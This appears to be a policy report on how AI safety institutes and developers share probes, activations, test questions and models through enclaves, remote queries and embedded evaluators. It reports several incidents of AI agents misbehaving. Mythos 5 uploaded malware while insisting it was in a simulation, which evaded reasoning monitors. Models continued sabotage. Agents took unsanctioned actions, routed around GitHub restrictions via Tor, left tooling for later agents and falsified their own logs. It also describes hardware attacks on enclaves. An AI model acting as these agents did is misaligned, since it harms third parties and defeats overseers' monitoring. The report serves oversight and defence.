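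For a probe, the developer should instead commit to a single one before the institute sends its own examples. Suppose a developer trains a test-recognition probe on each of 80 layers, and each probe has a 5% chance of passing the developer's test by luck. If the chances were independent, at least one would pass about 98% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸⁰). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a good score for the best of 80 probes is still weak evidence. Handing over only the probe wouldn't help, because the institute can't run it without activations.

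A probe's test score can be accurate and still mislead if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the runs in which a model recognises a test and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the model recognises 200 of 10,000 tests, the probe will flag 180 of those and 490 of the rest, so only 27% of its flags will be correct. The probe could still help the institute choose transcripts to review, but the institute shouldn't count each flag as a case of recognition.

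Running the institute's code on the developer's system lets the institute choose the question and the method while the activations stay where they are. The institute must still trust the developer to use the right model. As a check, the code could also have the model produce some ordinary answers with the randomness switched off, and the institute could compare them with answers it gets directly from the same version of the model.

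The developer will want to read the institute's code before it runs, because the code could hide private text in the results. Limiting the size of the results isn't enough, since a 16 KB file can hold a few thousand words. A secure enclave might let the institute keep its code private, but the developer would then need another way to control what the code outputs.

Raw activations let an institute repeat an analysis, change its assumptions and look for unexpected patterns. But complete activations for each run don't help if the developer chose the runs. OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack missed most of the activity, and activations from that set would have had the same gap. The institute should draw a random sample from a full list of runs, then watch the developer recompute the activations for a few of them.

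### What institutes and developers have exchanged

The agreement between UK AISI and Google DeepMind, announced on 11 December 2025, is broad enough to include interpretability data. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that Google DeepMind will share access to "proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two-way collaboration, with shared data and joint publications, but neither post mentions activations.

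The planned research is mostly on subjects other than interpretability. Both posts list monitoring models' written reasoning first, and both include AI's economic effects. Isaac and Larter add AI's effects on people's wellbeing, and mention interpretability only as a field that the monitoring work complements. But Google DeepMind (2025) named "explainability" as a subject of its work with the institute, and Fortune (2025) reported that the two would explore how models arrive at decisions. Such work could involve activations or rely on the written reasoning alone.

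A broader agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute's parent department promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models, which could mean anything from an early chat interface to the ability to read activations. The agreement, set out in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), lasts 36 months, is voluntary and is not legally binding. The parties may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. They should check whether this restriction covers activations from customers' conversations, because Nikolaou and colleagues argue that activations need the same protection as the text that produced them.

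UK AISI's alignment tests, which check whether models do what their developers intend, have mostly produced behavioural evidence. The November 2025 account covers three Anthropic models and doesn't mention internal data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-5 and examines whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so.

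In April 2026, UK AISI also reported what models did when placed partway through sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The institute cautioned that models were becoming more aware of evaluations, so Opus 4.7's result could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. A reliable probe would help to distinguish between these explanations.

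The institute's October 2026 inquiry into Mythos 5 also relied on text, including the model's raw written reasoning, according to The Indian Express. The public record therefore contains no regular exchange of activations, probes or other internal data between a safety institute and a developer. Private exchanges may have occurred, since most of the agreements are unpublished.

UK AISI has staff who could use such data. In July 2025, it introduced its research on "white box control", which uses a model's internals to help supervise it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also describes experiments on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. That December, the institute published a comparison of ten detection methods. Institutes can develop methods like these on models with public weights, then ask a developer to run the finished code on a closed one.

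### Are the results reliable enough?

The main argument for using interpretability data is that it doesn't depend on a model describing itself honestly. This could be valuable in cases like the one Anthropic analysed in September, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read models' written reasoning, but these missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

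Anthropic looked for doubts that the model hadn't expressed. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The company excluded cases where the nearby text raised the question, since the NLA might have been describing that text. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Signals for words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

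Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, because NLAs can invent things and the template lens gives only scores for single words. It regards agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that an idea was present in the activations. But a model can represent an idea without believing it, just as a person can consider a possibility and reject it. Anthropic says it puts more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, largely because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

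Some readings may also add nothing to what researchers could learn from the text. For example, one NLA description was that Mythos 5 was "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic accepts that this might only describe what the model was writing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem, in part by training models to reconstruct prompts from activations. A tool's description of an activation is poor evidence of a hidden belief if it could equally have come from the reconstructed prompt.

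Nikolaou and colleagues are more optimistic about interpretability. They argue that activations preserve all the information in a prompt, so a probe can't fail because information about the prompt is missing. However, the extra information also gives a probe more ways to succeed for the wrong reason. If every test in its training data has the same unusual formatting, the probe can score perfectly by detecting the formatting, even if the model never recognised a test. An institute can check for this by trying the probe on tests and ordinary tasks with the same format and subject.

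Text experiments can sometimes answer the question without exposing any internal data. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it was given. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change its actions. When Anthropic added a line to the output of the model's previous action saying explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. These experiments directly tested what would change the model's behaviour, and an institute could repeat them with only the transcript and the ability to run the model.

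An institute should usually try experiments like these first. If they leave an important question unanswered, it could reasonably run its own code on the developer's system next, which would let it choose the analysis while the activations stay there. The evidence so far is too weak to justify sending raw activations routinely. The case for sending them is strongest when an institute is developing a new tool and needs to explore the data freely. Even then, it could start with activations from public text, which would reveal the model's width but no customer conversations or secret test questions.

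## Choosing between sending a copy, supervised access and a secure enclave

An institute can learn about a model without taking a copy of it by running its own code on the developer's system. Other arrangements also let people use confidential material under some control. The arrangements differ in who can see or copy the material, what they cost and how independently the recipient can work.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who could copy it | Main cost | Recipient's independence |
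|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | The recipient sees the whole file | The recipient | Protecting the copy | High, as it can run any analysis |
| Remote queries | The holder sees the questions; the recipient sees approved answers | The recipient can copy only the answers | Reviewing each question | Low, as the holder can refuse |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators see many internal systems; the company can see much of their work | Evaluators, mostly from memory | Months of skilled staff time | Depends on the scope, funding and publication terms |
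| Classified government system | Cleared testers see the questions and answers | The government, if it hosts the model | Secure facilities and cleared staff | High towards the company, lower towards the government |
| Secure enclave | Each side sees its own material and the agreed output | Neither side, if the protection holds | Engineering and code review | Fairly high once both sides approve the code |

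### Sending a copy or answering queries

Sending an encrypted copy is the simplest arrangement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a file, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. An eavesdropper learns very little, but the recipient can copy the unlocked file as often as it likes. Sending a copy is therefore reasonable for a dozen jailbreak reports that an engineer has to read in full, but much harder to justify for a million customer conversations if the institute only wants to know how often people ask about pathogens.

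Remote queries would suit the conversations better. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendations in 2023. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server running software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, and gave the researchers mock data for writing their code. The researchers sent Dailymotion the code and an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without ever seeing the underlying records. Beers and Toner say this avoided an extensive legal review.

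The method also works on training data. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes an outside evaluator using the same OpenMined software, PySyft, to check a private training set for harmful content. An institute could use it to find out how much dangerous biology a model's training data contains. The Government Digital Service (GDS, 2025) describes a British government pilot that ran approved queries inside the networks of the NHS and the US National Cancer Institute. A secure enclave then added up the totals, so neither organisation saw the other's figures.

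The holder has a lot of control over remote queries. It can refuse a question, and Beers and Toner warn that a company could delete awkward logs or substitute another model. The answers may also be sensitive. When METR (2026) tests an unreleased model, only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or see its responses.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators working inside a company can follow up a surprising result the same day, without submitting a new request. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

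Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". However, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. They worried that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

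Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

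The six evaluators also have to keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle level would give a reviewer more information and the right to publish without approval, apart from redactions.

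Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company. A safety institute has an advantage here because the state funds it.

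OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's list of the resources on offer, which includes source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). Each evaluator gets only the resources that OpenAI has agreed are necessary for its assessment.

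Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the agreement limits them to certain models, periods and questions, and to interviews with employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

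The blogger thezvi quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

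thezvi welcomes these projects but says they fall far short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They may not be neutral, but the published terms support their criticism. An evaluator who must agree on the question in advance will find it hard to discover a problem that nobody has thought to ask about.

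Some results already appear in METR's list of publications. It includes reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, though it is unclear how much the embedded team contributed to them. It also includes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators can also learn a lot without working inside the company. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

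The embedded evaluators so far come from private organisations. A safety institute could ask for the same terms as METR, and its staff might then learn of a large training run well before a formal notice arrived. But they would work on company hardware, so they couldn't use classified information and would risk exposing the institute's secret questions.

### Testing on classified government systems

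Governments can ask a model their most sensitive questions if they test it on a classified system. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow this. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of various kinds, often using models with their safeguards turned off.

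A classified test can include real details of a weapon, which a proxy question can only approximate. If the government runs the model itself, the developer can't log the questions. But the developer must trust the government with the model's weights, and more people might see the results with each extra agency involved.

The results may also be classified. An engineer without clearance might then be told that a model had failed but not how, which would make the problem hard to fix. In the nuclear classifier project, the National Nuclear Security Administration avoided this by writing a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. An institute should agree on something similar before testing starts, because officials may be slow to declassify results afterwards.

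### Specifying who sees and verifies what

"Supervised access" can mean many different arrangements, so the parties need a precise way to describe it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents structured transparency, a framework from 2020, as a way to combine privacy technologies when organisations work together. The table applies the framework's five parts to an institute that wants to test a closed model with 3,000 secret biology questions.

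| Part | What the parties must settle | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Who may see what goes in | Only the institute sees the questions, and only the developer sees the weights |
| Output privacy | What the results may reveal | The institute sees the answers, and the developer sees one score |
| Input verification | How to check what goes in | The institute compares some answers with those of the released model |
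| Output verification | How to check the result | A signature from the hardware shows which code produced the score |
| Flow governance | Who can approve or change the process | Both sides approve the code, and either can refuse another run |

The framework is useful even without special technology. For example, a developer's promise not to log test questions provides input privacy, but no way to verify that the promise is kept. Anthropic's redaction rules deal with output privacy, and METR's right to object publicly gives readers a partial check on those rules.

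### How an enclave works

A secure enclave can enforce much of such a specification. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process for a test in which the institute must not see the model's weights and the developer must not see the questions:

1. **Encrypted memory.** One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The party that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
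2. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these fingerprints with a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built into it. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. The report must also contain a fresh random number from that party, so nobody can reuse an old report.
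3. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the parties send their material through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. A party that has already uploaded an encrypted file can now release the key to it.
4. **Execution.** The enclave runs the test code after both sides have approved it.
5. **Restricted output.** The software sends only the agreed results, to the agreed recipients.
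6. **Deletion.** The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which makes anything left in its memory unreadable.

The second step is useful only if the parties know what the fingerprinted software does. Ideally, each layer has public source code that anyone can build to get an identical fingerprint. A party without the expertise can have an auditor do this. Nobody can check the lowest layers this way, because the chip maker keeps that code secret.

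### Two pilots

OpenMined tested the process in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. Each organisation set up a server that held its material and a mock version with the same format but invented contents.

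A researcher could inspect the mock versions and write the evaluation code without seeing either original. The researcher then submitted the code with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed it. They could also check the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. Attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the signatures. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave, which returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

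The whole process of writing and approving the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, including the transfers, so people accounted for about 96% of the time. (Beers and Toner put the run itself at "under two hours", but Trask and colleagues conducted the pilot and give the more precise figure.)

The pilot showed that an institute and a developer could jointly approve a computation in a single call. The human work shouldn't grow much with the size of the test, because the two sides review the code rather than the questions. The 26 minutes and 52 seconds of human time comes to more than five minutes per question for a five-question test, but would be about half a second per question for a test of 3,000.

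But real approvals would probably take much longer. Everyone was on the call at once, the half hour did not include setting up the servers or negotiating a contract, and a mistake would have revealed only public material. Anthropic's security team would surely read the code more carefully if a leak could expose Claude.

The result is also weak evidence about the most advanced models. Even the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up only about 3 GB at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 of them for its weights alone:

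(10¹² × 2 bytes) ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes) = 25

The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of these exchanges could reveal details of the model. The pilot did not test this risk, and it let the outside researcher see the whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide.

A second pilot used real confidential data. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had processed before, from a reserve kept by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not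 see the prompts or responses.

This is the closest public example of a safety institute and a developer using an enclave to protect material that both wanted to keep secret. But the model fitted on one H100, so the difficulties of using a large cluster remain unresolved. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores or running times. It cites NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the loss of computing speed, and again identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

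CAISI agreed in March 2026 to study such methods with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that they will use PySyft for evaluations in which the model, data or test must stay confidential, and that the research will inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't give a timetable or name a developer. The renamed institute has reportedly stopped publishing its research, so the results may be slow to reach others.

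### What could break the guarantee

An enclave protects the parties only from code they haven't approved. If approved code copies the questions to an outside address, whether by mistake or on purpose, the attestation will still be valid, because the enclave is running the code both sides signed. Reviewers therefore need to look for every way data could leave the enclave, including through error messages and logs.

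This is harder when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that a party could hide part of its code if software first checks that the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code used proprietary functions that the evaluators could neither inspect nor check against a list.

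AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not reproduce individual builds of the operating system. An institute with more sensitive questions should ask for a different cloud provider and check the attestation itself, though none of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts.

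Even correct code can reveal secrets through its output. Suppose an institute asks how many of a developer's 10,000 customers have asked about a certain toxin, and the answer is 412. It then repeats the question, leaving out one customer, and gets 411. The institute now knows this customer asked about the toxin. To reduce this risk, the developer can add a little random noise to each answer, refuse questions about nearly identical groups, or limit the number of questions.

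Limiting output size protects a model much better than it protects a test. An output of 3,000 answers of 2 KB each totals 6 MB. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 GB, so even malicious code could smuggle out less than a thousandth of 1% of them in a single run. But 3,000 test questions of 500 bytes each take up only 1.5 MB, so all of them would easily fit in the output. The developer should therefore receive something far smaller, such as a single score. A whole-number score from 0 to 3,000 carries less than 12 bits of information, about as much as one and a half letters of text.

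Side channels are features of how a computation runs, such as its timing, power use or network traffic, that leak information about it. If a refusal takes one second and a full answer takes 20, a cloud provider that can time each response can estimate how often the model refused. The parties could make every response take 20 seconds, but a test with 2,700 refusals and 300 full answers, run one at a time, would then take almost 17 hours instead of about two and a half. Releasing all the answers together at the end would be faster, but the total running time would still reveal something about how often the model refused.

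Attacks published in 2025 show that someone with physical access to a server can sometimes extract secrets from its enclaves. Trask and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a cloud provider could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory. In one of the attacks, TEE.fail, academic researchers extracted secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors. On Intel machines, these included keys for signing attestation reports. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave and trick the parties into sending it their secrets. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for AI chips.

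These attacks require physical access to the hardware, and chip makers generally don't promise to prevent them. The people with the easiest access work for whoever runs the data centre, which makes a developer's data centre a poor place to protect an institute's questions and an institute's a poor place to protect the developer's weights. A guarded site run by a third company is better, provided both parties have evidence, separate from the attestation, that the enclave is really there.

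### The cost of purely cryptographic methods

Some methods don't require trusting a chip maker. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. Secure multiparty computation splits each secret into pieces that look random, and several computers work on the pieces together without any one of them holding the whole secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without learning its secret inputs.

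These methods are generally too slow to run a large language model through a full test. An enclave with a 5% overhead would turn a one-hour test into one of 63 minutes. A method that made it 1,000 times slower would need about 42 days, and published methods for large models have often slowed them by at least this much. The costs arise in different places:

| Method | Main source of cost | More practical use |
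|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Each operation on encrypted numbers takes far more work | Simple sums and probes |
| Multiparty computation | The computers must exchange large amounts of data at each layer | Checking whether two institutes hold the same jailbreaks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Producing a proof takes much longer than the calculation itself | Spot checks that a developer used the agreed model |

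Zero-knowledge proofs have another limitation when tests are secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that two proposals for using these proofs to audit models let the developer see the whole audit. The proof would show that the developer hadn't switched models, but the developer could still train its next model on the questions.

A simple probe is a good candidate for homomorphic encryption because it needs only multiplication and addition. An institute could encrypt the probe's 8,192 weights and send them to the developer, who would apply them to an activation and return an encrypted score that only the institute could read. This would keep the probe secret without requiring the developer to hand over its activations. But the institute could calculate every number in an activation from the scores of 8,192 sufficiently different probes,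 so the developer should limit how many it accepts.

### Matching the arrangement to the material

Whether an enclave is worth the effort depends on how hard it would be to replace the questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, but many tests are public, so this is weak evidence of how often developers misuse private ones. Still, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that has seen a test could deliberately train its model to underperform on it. An enclave could be worthwhile if the questions took experts months to write, but a promise not to log them is probably enough if the institute can write new ones in an afternoon.

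An enclave also gives the developer little information for fixing its model, so the institute should decide in advance which failed questions it is willing to reveal.

None of these technologies helps much with training-start notices, because an official has to read a notice to act on it. An enclave could add up the computing power reported in several companies' notices without revealing any one company's figure, but it couldn't verify the figures.

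| Material and purpose | First choice | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous responses: repairing a flaw | Encrypted transfer of the failures | Who may open the file, and when they must delete it |
| Dangerous responses: studying customer conversations | Remote queries | How many questions the institute may ask, and the smallest group they may cover |
| Dangerous responses: testing a closed model with secret questions | An enclave if the questions are hard to replace; otherwise ordinary access with a no-logging promise | Who hosts the enclave, and which failures the developer will see |
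| Dangerous responses: testing with classified questions | A classified government system | What uncleared engineers may learn |
| Training-start notice: planning tests | Encrypted transfer to named officials | Who else in government may read it |
| Training-start notice: checking doubtful figures | A visit to inspect the developer's records | Which records and staff are available |
| Interpretability data: one planned analysis | The institute's code on the developer's system | How to confirm the model version and the full list of runs |
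| Interpretability data: open-ended research | Institute staff inside the company | Whether they can choose new questions, and who can redact their report |
| Interpretability data: an analysis whose code is also secret | An enclave, starting with a small model | Which functions the hidden code may call, and how large the output may be |

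## Protecting the material once another organisation has it

After an encrypted transfer, the recipient has to lock the file, monitor who opens it and delete it, because the sender no longer can. The sender can only set conditions and check that the recipient meets them. How strict these conditions should be depends on who might want the material.

### Who might take it

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves. They would especially want unfixed flaws in a leading model's safeguards, and they can spend years placing one person inside an institute. Criminals usually want something they can use or sell quickly, such as a working jailbreak, or they threaten to publish stolen files unless the victim pays.

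Insiders can steal material without breaking in. An employee of the New South Wales Treasury in Australia illegally downloaded more than 5,600 sensitive government documents, according to SecuritySenses, a website that collects posts from security companies. A monitoring tool detected the bulk transfer, but someone copying five documents a week would have been much harder to notice.

Contractors expose the material to more people and computers, which the sender may not know about. An institute might rent its servers from one company and hire another to grade responses, and either could lose the material.

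AI agents under test are a newer danger, because the recipient runs them on its own network. They may take or reveal material simply because doing so helps with a task. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute's code names for companies and tests give little protection against an agent that can make such inferences.

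### Security levels and markings

The best-known security standard for AI developers is set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
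| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and two-factor login. The third also requires keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme against insider threats. The fourth requires much stronger isolation and protection while the material is in use. The fifth adds completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

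These levels are only a partial guide for an institute. As TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out, RAND wrote them for the theft of model weights, and they don't measure whether a sandbox can contain an agent. Some of the protections also depend on the size of the weights. At a limit of 1 MB a second, the 800 GB of weights in a 400-billion-parameter model would take more than nine days to copy, while a dataset of 3,000 records at 200 KB each would take ten minutes.

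A sender that mainly fears criminals and insiders could ask for the third security level, plus separate limits on how many records each person can open. Unfixed jailbreaks for a leading model need the fourth level because foreign states would want them.

Governments mark information according to the damage a leak would do. Britain has three levels. OFFICIAL covers most government work, and staff add "SENSITIVE" where a file needs tighter handling. SECRET is for information whose loss could threaten lives or seriously damage the country's security, and people who use it regularly need security vetting and specially assured computers. TOP SECRET is for the most serious cases, with deeper vetting and stricter controls. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A reader needs both a clearance and a reason to see the particular file.

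The United States also has rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. CUI can include a company's trade secrets once an agency holds them. Staff must mark the material, store it in a controlled environment and share it only for a lawful government purpose. The lawful-purpose condition still allows wide sharing within government, so a developer should ask which limits on sharing the agency can add.

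If a contractor holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) for an agency, its contract will normally require it to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171. The 2024 revision has 97 security requirements, covering subjects such as access, logging, incident response and the disposal of old disks. The Defense Department still uses the previous revision, which has 110. The CUI rules don't cover a developer's own copy of its transcripts unless the developer holds that copy for the government.

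A marking obliges people to handle a file carefully but is not evidence that they do. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a contractor that prepares training data, had left documents about its work for Meta, Google and xAI open to anyone with the link, including some labelled "confidential". A sender should therefore ask for evidence of the recipient's security, such as the results of its latest outside penetration test and what it has fixed since. The sender could also pick one record and ask for a list of everyone who has opened it.

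### Custody from arrival to deletion

The recipient can organise its work in eight steps, each of which tends to fail in a recognisable way.

1. **Inventory.** The recipient numbers each file and lists every copy, including backups, excerpts in draft reports and anything it has sent to an automatic grader. If somebody finds a copy that isn't on the list, there are probably others.
2. **Separate storage.** Each developer's material gets its own encrypted area and key, away from the machines that run agents. A warning sign is that an agent, or an employee on another project, can see the file names.
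3. **Named access.** The recipient approves individuals for particular files and removes them when their work ends. Shared accounts are a bad sign, as is a list that only grows. Faulty software can also defeat a good list. In a two-week exercise, UK AISI had AI models search a staging copy of its research platform for mistakes, and found a cloud misconfiguration that let attackers impersonate other users. It fixed the problem, but an intruder using it could have appeared in the records as an approved colleague.
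4. **Logging.** The system records every file that someone opens, searches for or copies, and in which session. It keeps these logs where neither reviewers nor agents can change them, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own record. The logging has failed if nobody can find out within an hour who opened record 212 last Tuesday.
5. **Export limits.** Data should leave only through a gateway, which ASD (2022), the Australian Signals Directorate, describes as controlling the flow of data into and out of an organisation's network. The gateway should block every destination that staff have not approved. If reviewers photograph their screens or email files to themselves, the approved route is probably too slow.
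6. **Retention date.** Each file has a deletion date, and a named person must give a written reason to extend it. The step is failing if dates pass without either a deletion or an extension.
7. **Proof of deletion.** Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. The recipient can destroy the key to the encrypted area, which makes its backups unreadable too, then send the sender the log entry and an account of any unencrypted excerpts. A certificate that arrives an hour after the request, when the backups take a day to check, is worth very little.
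8. **Breach notice.** Both sides name a contact who can answer at night, and the recipient reports suspicions before it has confirmed them. The clearest failure is a sender that first hears of a breach from a journalist.

### UK AISI's safeguards before and after July 2026

UK AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 failed mainly at the fifth step. The institute had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't anticipated that they would use it to act against real people. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. UK AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't reassess this quickly enough as models improved.

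The first alert came from data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Staff started reviewing its activity within minutes, then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the security team might not have noticed until much later.

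Ten of the 122 runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned actions. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines didn't isolate the agents because they could all reach the same public website.

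UK AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems, and it doesn't mention any loss of developers' material. But an agent that can send files to strangers could also send them anything confidential in its sandbox. The institute should therefore keep secret questions and developers' documents out of any environment with open internet access, unless the test needs them.

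UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- It had tightened its controls on internet access. In August it had said that staff would have to justify such access for each evaluation.
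- It had introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run. The August plan was for a system that could flag or block actions outside the task.
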